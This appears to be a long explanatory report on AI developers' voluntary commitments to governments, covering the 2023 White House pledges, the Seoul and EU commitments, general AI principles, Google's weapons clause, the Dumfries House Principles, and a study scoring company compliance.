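# Do AI developers keep specific voluntary commitments to governments?

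## What a voluntary commitment is and how compliance is judged

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government to do something the law does not require. Governments have collected such promises from industry for decades, mostly about pollution and energy use. Since 2023 they have also collected them from AI developers, and in particular from the companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The main promises are:

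- July 2023: the White House voluntary AI commitments
- November 2023: the pre-release testing agreement at the Bletchley Park summit
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- July 2025: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- September 2026: the White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The European code differs a little from the others because it accompanies a binding statute, the EU's AI Act. The others carry no penalty. President Trump told reporters that the 2026 accord was "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

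Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, follows an older classification of voluntary programmes into three types: agreements between government and industry, open challenges that any firm may take up or ignore, and codes that an industry writes for itself. Agreements come closest to regulation, because officials strongly expect the companies that sign to comply and often hint at rules if they do not. The AI promises are mostly agreements, since officials sought them from particular companies and published the names. Harrison also warns against applying lessons from one type to another. For instance, some Dutch environmental covenants were legally binding contracts, so their results may reveal little about agreements that are not binding.

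### Three promises side by side

The Seoul document of 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains three very different promises. The companies undertake to develop and deploy their frontier models "responsibly". They affirm that they will "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. They also undertake to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do at set danger levels.

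A commitment to develop AI responsibly is a general principle, which states a value or aim but doesn't name any act that a developer must perform to keep it. Suppose a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers a month after its release. The developer can reply that it tested for whatever seemed likely at the time, and a critic who disagrees has to bring a standard of responsibility from somewhere else. No record, public or secret, would settle the dispute. The Seoul commitments tie "responsibly" to a list of more detailed undertakings, which give the word its content. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes a similar sentence from the 2026 accord: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

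The promise to invest in protecting weights is narrower, but one extra security engineer counts as an investment, and probably any large company could point to one. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) had used tighter wording ten months earlier. In it, the companies agreed to limit access to weights to people whose job requires it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. These promises come much closer to specific commitments, which name an act, who must do it and preferably a date, so that an outsider could say whether the company did it.

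An outsider can tell whether a company has kept a specific security commitment only by seeing the evidence, such as access logs, personnel files and the layout of its internal network. The company holds all of this, and outsiders see it only if the company admits an auditor or official, or if an employee leaks it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accept that a company may have sound security reasons for publishing little on the subject. A commitment is verifiable if someone other than the company can check it, either from public documents or through an auditor or official with access, so a commitment can be specific without being verifiable.

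A promise to publish a document by a fixed date is specific and easy to check, because after the deadline anyone can look for the document online. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had failed to publish a safety framework. Checking still takes some judgement, because somebody must decide whether a thin policy statement counts as a framework. A company can also meet the deadline with a document full of vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments vague enough to make it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

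Vague commitments are harder to score consistently. Wang and colleagues broke the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. Two of the researchers, using the same rubric, separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363. The team names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements.

The wording of a commitment also affects whether a missed deadline counts as a breach. On 3 December 2026, officials met the signatories of the September accord to set dates for some of its steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cites a White House statement that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that has not hired an auditor by the deadline will have broken its commitment,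 but a late committee meeting is harder to call a breach because the company only said it would aim for that date.

### What "does it work?" can mean

People who ask whether voluntary commitments work may be asking any of three questions, which they often confuse: whether the company did what it promised, whether it would have done so anyway, and whether harm fell. From here on, "compliance" refers only to the first. A company complies if it does what the text says, whatever its reasons and whatever the results. The "additional effect" is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment.

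Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both promise to publish a report on safety tests with every major model. Alder already did this for its last four models, because its business customers refuse to buy without a report. Birch has never published one and had no plans to. After signing, each company releases three models. Alder publishes reports on all three, and Birch publishes a report on one.

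Alder's compliance is three out of three and Birch's is one out of three. For the additional effect, subtract the reports each company would have published without the promise from those it did publish:

- Alder: 3 − 3 = 0
- Birch: 1 − 0 = 1

Alder would rank far above Birch on compliance, but only Birch's report exists because of the promise. The example also doesn't show whether the promise reduced harm. Perhaps nobody reads the reports, or the tests miss the problem that causes the harm.

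An industry may meet a voluntary target without doing much more than it would have done anyway. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* describes how German industry associations pledged in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 percent from its 1987 level by 2005, and had met most of their targets by 2000. Cement was the only industry with data going back far enough for a comparison, and its fuel efficiency improved at about the same annual rate under the pledge as it had, on average, over the previous two decades. Under Britain's 2001 climate change agreements, firms that missed their targets could buy emissions rights from others. Emissions in the first two years fell well below the targets, but the rights stayed cheap and few were traded, which suggests that most firms found the targets easy to meet.

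To measure a programme's additional effect, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest method is to compare the latest figures with those of an earlier year, but this counts improvements that would have happened anyway. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is better, but the firms that join may be the ones already inclined to act. Harrison notes that the evaluator cannot simply ask firms either, because a firm that volunteers to hold off regulation wants officials to believe both that it has done a great deal and that the market would keep it doing so without any rules. She adds a harder comparison, between the programme and what a law would have achieved in its place, which is the relevant one whenever the law is a real alternative to the promise.

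Evaluators have less evidence for AI than they had for cement. They don't have two decades of earlier data, and most of the leading developers have signed, so there is hardly any comparison group. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, describing what they did and whether the promise changed their actions.

Pollution research shows the risk of judging harm by the wrong measure. Canada requires factories to report their toxic releases publicly, but under this scheme they decide whether to cut them. Between 1993 and 1998, the total weight of on-site releases fell by 30 percent. When Harrison and a colleague weighted the same releases by toxicity, the total rose by 9 percent. Published frameworks and completed tests can also be counted, but the counts may or may not track danger. Harm is even harder to judge for the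 gravest risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Such events are so rare that several years without one would look much the same whether or not the promises helped.

### Ways of falling short

The simplest way to avoid the work a voluntary commitment requires is not to sign it. A company that doesn't sign breaks no promise, but it may still benefit if the signatories' efforts hold off regulation. Economists call this free riding.

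A signatory can do part of what it promised. The 2023 White House text lists the areas that companies should cover in red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. One of these areas is whether a model can copy itself. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which is arguably a precursor to self-copying.

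A company can also keep a commitment without publishing evidence that it did. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories did not promise to publish evidence, so a zero in the scores of Wang and colleagues means that the researchers found no public proof, and the company may still have done what it promised. Weak reporting requirements are not unique to AI. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require them to monitor at all.

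Reinterpretation is subtler, because the company can plausibly claim that it has complied. The White House signatories agreed either to set up rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses in their models or to extend their existing "bug bounty programs", which paid for reports of software flaws, to AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer that even such a narrow programme arguably meets the wording, and the "or" in the promise makes that hard to dispute. The scope clause left even more room for reinterpretation. In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any on the market, so a developer slightly behind the leader could have decided that they didn't apply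 to its next release. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Finally, a company can rewrite its promise. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. A company that weakens its safety framework and says why may therefore remain in compliance, at least on that point. An evaluator has to decide whether to judge the company by the original version or the one in force at the time.

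### Why governments ask and companies agree

Governments use voluntary commitments partly because they are quick. Wang and colleagues observe that voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting an aim and follow one approach in several countries. Officials can see how a rule might work before writing it. Governments also fear hurting output and jobs, which Böhringer and Rutherford give as the reason many rich countries had grown reluctant to tax or regulate polluters.

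Often, though, a bill lacks the votes to pass. In September 2026 US senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions from AI developers and send in government auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to become law, since Trump had said that existing powers were adequate. On the morning of 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. That same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The White House accord is also dated 29 September.

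Companies make voluntary commitments for several reasons. Some of what they promise saves them money or pleases customers, investors and staff, and some signatories of environmental programmes merely wanted recognition for work already under way. Signing early also lets a company influence later policy. Amazon's head of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, said that the 2023 commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with policymakers in America and abroad. In a European Commission survey, roughly two thirds of industry respondents named the chance to forgo or postpone regulation as the most important benefit of a voluntary agreement. Harrison considers this motive ambiguous, which matters for any verdict, because a firm may want to reach the same goal more cheaply than a regulator would allow, or it may want an easier goal.

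### First step or substitute

One expectation that follows from these motives is that promises are a first step towards rules. In 2023 the Biden administration presented its commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments valuable but insisted that they "must lead towards future binding regulations". The 2026 accord contains a weaker version of the idea, that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

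On the other view, promises delay rules by taking their place. Some who expect this welcome it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, supports the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. Critics of voluntary programmes fear the same outcome, and there is a precedent in climate policy. According to Böhringer and Rutherford, campaigns for voluntary agreements led several countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

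Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Answering that requires knowing what legislators would have done without the promises, a baseline that evaluators often lack. The order of events helps a little in the American case of September 2026, because the Senate talks had already stalled when the executives signed the accord. The signed accord therefore cannot have caused that stall, though senators may have known that something like it was coming.

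## General AI principles and what they changed

Between 2016 and 2023, companies, governments and professional bodies mostly published general AI principles. These are the baseline for judging the later commitments, in which governments asked AI developers to take specific actions by set dates. The extra precision is of little use if a promise to publish a safety framework changes a company's conduct no more than a promise to be fair.

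### The spread of principles

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body for working out good practice, which charities and universities later joined. Its members endorse tenets such as trying to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. Other bodies soon published similar lists. The Australian researcher Roger Clarke compared 22 such documents. The oldest is the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from 1942, but the next dates from 2016, and at least eight come from 2017. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 documents, 88 percent of them from after 2016. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but no single principle appeared in all 84.

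Governments joined in through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted its AI principles, which cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the most advanced models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists many matters, from fairness to privacy, that need "to be addressed". Only governments signed it, and they encouraged developers to be open, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they measure and reduce dangers. A developer that published nothing would therefore not be breaking a promise. Some companies joined a separate agreement on testing at the same summit.

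Members of bodies such as the Partnership on AI could stay in good standing without changing much. The digital-rights group Access Now left the partnership in October 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. This is only one departing member's judgement, but the partnership's tenets contained little that could be measured.

### Why principles may fail to guide conduct

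*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known argument against relying on principles. Mittelstadt noticed that lists of AI principles had come to resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Medicine has had some success with its short list, so one might expect a similar list to work for AI.

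Mittelstadt replies that the list works in medicine because other features of the profession support it. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer owes its main duties to its shareholders or employer, and the people its systems affect may not be its customers. Doctors also inherit a long professional tradition with detailed norms for particular cases. They put principles into daily practice through tested methods such as ethics committees and consent rules. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence to practise, whereas nobody needs a licence to train a model.

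He adds that agreement on words can hide disagreement about what they require. For example, a bank that promises to lend fairly with an AI model could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or approve everyone above the same estimated chance of repaying. If the groups differ in how often they repay, the bank usually can't do both, but it can claim to have kept its promise either way.

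This argument about institutions doesn't show that principles have no effect on the people who read them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested for such an effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics for decades. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each ending in a decision about a matter such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer or reporting a problem. They told one group to consider the ACM code when deciding and gave a control group no such instruction. The two groups' decisions showed no statistically significant difference on any story, among either the students or the professionals.

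The result is weaker than it sounds. With 168 people in two equal groups, the study was likely to detect a difference on a yes-or-no question only if the gap was about 20 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also reported what they would do in an imaginary case, without pressure from a manager or deadline. Reading a code once in a survey is different from working for years at a firm that trains and promotes people by it. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that simply showing developers good principles will change what they do.

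### Principles as a source of vocabulary and law

Defenders of principles can accept all of this and still expect principles to have an effect by shaping later rules. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) offered its short list partly as a basis for future laws, technical standards and best practices.

Traces of general AI principles appear in the law. The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" in words close to the OECD's, and its preamble refers to the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Brazil's national AI strategy lists "accountability" among its principles. According to the *Appendix* of international principles compiled by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, an Australian advisory body, a Brazilian bill of May 2023 includes "accountability, responsibility and full reparation for damage", and a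 court could order such reparation. The Bletchley governments described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Six months later, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments used almost the same definition to specify which models their promises covered.

This is good evidence that the vocabulary spread, but it is harder to say whether the principles caused the rules. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, and the EU would probably have passed some AI law even without an agreed list of values. It would still have needed a definition of AI, and the OECD's saved its legislators some work. Mittelstadt worried that company declarations would give policymakers a reason not to regulate, but the European case suggests that this is not inevitable.

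### Google's promise on weapons

A list of principles can also contain a clause that a company could clearly break. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Most were general, such as that AI should be socially beneficial. But Pichai also listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

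Google made this promise to the public, not to a government, so it falls just outside the definition of a voluntary commitment. It is still a useful case because anyone who learned that Google was building a missile's targeting system could have called it a breach. The promise also seems to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles only partly explain the withdrawal.

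The clause was open to interpretation. Google later sold cloud computing to the Israeli government, and in December 2022 it won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract. Some employees thought these deals broke the spirit of the promise, but Google could point to the words "principal purpose", since a general cloud service is not a weapon even if an army uses it.

In February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, defended the change by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. In place of the list, Google promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The list's precise wording did not prevent the retreat, but it made the retreat obvious, and journalists reported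 it within hours because they could compare the old page with the new one. A company can drift away from a vaguer promise, such as being "socially beneficial", without changing the text.

Other developers had already relaxed their rules on military use. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed exceptions that let selected government agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its restrictions on weapons design and domestic surveillance. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although the models' terms generally banned military use. These were rules for customers, which is not quite the same as a promise about what a company will build. But all three companies relaxed them within about a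 year, and each company that accepted military work made it harder for the rest to refuse.

### What a reporting form adds

Another way to make general principles easier to check is to ask every company the same questions about them. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, after talks that began at their Hiroshima summit. Its eleven broad actions include identifying risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, and investing in security. Some are close to specific, but none has a deadline, and the code on its own gave outsiders no way to tell who was following it.

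In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with the code. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects including how an organisation classifies risks, handles incidents and helps people recognise AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Thirteen companies pledged at the launch to take part. The first round, published that April, contained twenty reports. All six American companies that had pledged (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) submitted one.

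The form doesn't make the eleven actions any more precise, and a company can fill it with flattering generalities. Its main contribution is to let outsiders see who has answered. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed reports, while Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not. The last three had never pledged to file, so they broke no promise. The exercise is an open challenge in Harrison's sense, and the companies that take part are probably those with the most to show. Readers can compare the participants' answers to the same questions, and a company's later report will look odd if it omits a practice described in its earlier one.

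### The Dumfries House Principles

New general principles kept appearing after AI developers began making specific commitments. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten general principles, three months after meeting AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes how the text grew out of confidential discussions that the foundation, a British charity, arranged. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. The foundation said the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

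It is unclear which companies, if any, have committed to the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the companies signatories, but Politis' *Machina Carta* reports that nobody signed an official document. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) also reports that no company formally signed, and cites royal sources who took the companies' help with drafting and presence at the reception as signs of support. George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company welcomed the principles, which is not a commitment to follow them.

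The table lists the ten headings, as given in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), and whether an outsider could show that a developer had broken each one.

| Principle, shortened | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|
| AI is an engine of human progress | No; this is a claim about AI |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | No; it describes an attitude |
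| AI must serve people and the environment | No; there is no measure of service |
| Power should not be unaccountable | No; there is nobody to whom a company must answer |
| Humans stay accountable where stakes are ultimate | In some cases, but mostly against users of AI |
| The principles cover the physical world too | No; it only sets the scope |
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Only if a developer did no testing at all |
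| Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | No; there is no agreed share |
| AI should expand fulfilling work | No; there is no target or date |
| AI should expand education for the young and disadvantaged | No; there is no target or date |

The principle on human accountability comes closest to a specific commitment, because of the detail under its heading. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty must remain human, and the human's part must be more than ceremonial. Thesis9, relying on Politico's reporting, adds that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, in areas such as health and justice. If a health insurer let a model refuse claims and gave patients no way to reach a person, a patient could prove it with a few letters. But the insurer would be the one in breach,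 and it took no part in drafting the principles. If the insurer had a clerk approve 300 refusals an hour, proving that the approval was ceremonial would require its internal records.

Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports a call for rigorous testing before deployment, under the heading on safety and transparency. A developer that released a model without any tests would clearly fall short. But the large developers at the reception already test their models, so they would have to change little to comply, and there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a thin set of tests is "rigorous".

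The principles are least definite about the most serious dangers. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) cites a passage on absolute limits for biological weapons, AI that copies itself autonomously and attacks on critical systems. The principles leave those limits to international agreement, so developers have no set limit to breach until governments agree on one.

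Thesis9 makes the best case for the text, arguing that journalists and campaigners can quote it against a company that later removes any route to a human appeal or manipulates children. Google's weapons clause worked partly in that way, but Google had written it about its own products, and nobody had to argue over whether it applied. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers now had to turn them into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Mittelstadt identified much the same gap between principles and practice in 2019.

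The principles may still lead to rules. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. According to Thesis9, Burnham has also warned that waiting until that summit would be too slow.

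## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI developers had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government. Unlike most lists of principles, several of them name acts that a company could visibly fail to perform, and a research team has since scored every signatory against them. According to the White House text, the companies promised, in short, to:

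1. red-team every major new model, using outside experts as well as staff
2. work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments, and join or set up a forum for safety standards
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or provenance records (data showing where a file came from) for AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether a given item came from their systems
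6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to understand the technology

The promise to publish a report with each significant model is the most specific, because anyone can see when a model comes out without one. The promise on societal risks is close to a general principle, since the companies "commit generally" to aims such as protecting children. The watermarking promise falls between these two. It covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark and sets no deadline for developing one, so a slow company could release image generators for years without clearly breaking it. The other promises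 have no deadlines either.

### Who signed, and who checked

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024.

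These companies do very different things but signed essentially the same text. Palantir sells data software and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, did not build frontier models, yet it made the same promise as OpenAI about guarding model weights.

Neither the White House nor the companies set up a way to monitor the commitments. On the day of the first announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order expanding on the commitments, and President Trump later rescinded the order. Nobody withdrew the commitments themselves, and no regulation has replaced them, so they presumably still formally stand.

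### How the researchers scored the companies

No official body monitors compliance, so the fullest evidence comes from Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, who used the 30 yes-or-no indicators introduced in the opening section. They took each indicator word for word from the White House text, with between two and seven for each commitment. For example, the commitment on weight security has three indicators, which cover secure storage, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access.

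The researchers then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They read blogs, technical reports, policies and system cards, and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

Two researchers scored the companies and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies earned a point on about half of the pairs, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect, though the paper calls it substantial. A gap of one or two points between companies means little.

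Wang and colleagues published the study at a conference in October 2025, and its reported overall mean varies. It is 52 percent in the abstract on the conference's website, 54 percent in the published paper's abstract, and 53.3 percent in the paper's main text. The figures here come from the main text, except for company-by-company details, which come from a longer version.

### What they found

The 16 companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four points (13.3 percent), but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

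| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14 companies got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two companies showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Two companies covered every risk on the White House list |
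| AI for public benefit | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | One company documented an insider-threat programme |

Companies did best where publishing helps sell their products. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, a result Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon and Google, for instance, described their adversarial testing but not the results.

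Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. To earn it, a company had to share non-public information through a lasting arrangement, so testimony to the Senate did not count.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the month of the first White House announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

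Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points. Removing those two indicators narrows the gap only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so something else must explain most of it. Members were mostly the developers with the strongest models, who probably had the most reason to test their models and write about that testing.

### Marks for promises that did not apply

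The 92 percent score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because only eight of the 16 companies make models that generate sound or images. Wang and colleagues gave the other eight all four points by default, since they had nothing to watermark. Among the eight companies that the promise covered, six earned full marks, Stability AI earned three of four points and Apple earned none, for an average of about 84 percent.

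The default points change how individual companies compare. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, scored 11 out of 30. The company-by-company data confirm that its main models generated neither sound nor images and that four of its 11 points were defaults. It earned the other seven for joining a forum, running a small bug bounty programme, reporting its model's capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses, empowering its safety team, and working with a child-protection charity. If the four indicators that did not apply are left out, the calculation becomes:

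- with default points: 11 ÷ 30 = 37 percent
- without them: (11 − 4) ÷ (30 − 4) = 7 ÷ 26 = 27 percent

Adobe also scored 11 out of 30, but it makes image generators and earned its four watermarking points, so its score stays at 37 percent. The two companies are tied in the published ranking, although Adobe kept a larger share of the promises that applied to it.

Default points also explain why the paper gives two averages for weight security. In the detailed data, the researchers gave Palantir all three weight-security points because, to their knowledge, it was not a frontier developer. This produces the 22.9 percent average in the main text. Scoring Palantir zero produces the 17 percent average in the abstract and the statement that eleven companies scored zero. Removing all default points, for both watermarking and Palantir's weight security, lowers the overall average from 53 to 49 percent.

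### What a zero means

A more serious objection is that the researchers counted a lack of disclosure as failure. IBM sells security services to its clients but did not clearly say that it used them when training its own Granite models, so it scored zero on weight security. It may well protect its own models in the same way.

Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Using only company documents also lets every company raise its own score by publishing more. This is a good reason to grade disclosure, but the 53 percent therefore measures documented compliance, and actual compliance could be much higher.

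Secrecy about security is easier to defend, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. The researchers accept this, but note that each of the three weight-security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without added risk. That seems right for statements as general as the ones that earned points. Anthropic, for example, received the insider-threat point because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider-threat programme. Saying so doesn't help a thief, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the programme works unless the company also lets an auditor or official check.

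Some of the scoring was stricter than the promises. The text lets companies reward outside reports through either new prizes or an extended bug bounty programme, but the researchers scored these as separate indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50 percent. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so counting either as full compliance would raise the average for that promise from 34 to 50 percent.

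The choice of model also affected the scores. The team scored each company on its flagship and chose Phi-4 for Microsoft, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft lost the point for safety evaluations because Phi-4's technical report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The July 2023 scope clause limited the promise to publish such results to models more powerful than any then on the market, and Phi-4 probably did not qualify.

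Other scores were generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment covers every major release. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team deliberately gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

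Other judgements are hard to reconcile with each other. Cohere earned the point for reporting its model's limitations by listing the languages the model supports. OpenAI did not earn it, even though its system card for o1 described several safety problems, because the card had no comprehensive account of the model's limitations. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outside reports, on the grounds that it had extended its bug bounty to problems with its models. But Transformer had reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded those problems. The researchers cite an OpenAI page from 2023, so a later change in the programme probably doesn't explain the difference.

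These errors make some scores too high and others too low, but they are small compared with the gap between OpenAI's and Apple's scores. The broad ranking of the companies is therefore more reliable than any single score.

### Promise or habit

None of this shows that the companies acted because they had promised to. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. The early group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies' existing practices were closer to the commitments.

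The detailed scores support this suspicion. The first seven signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and Inflection, which signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored no better than Adobe or Stability AI. Inflection is only one company, but its score suggests that the early signatories stood out because of the kind of company they were.

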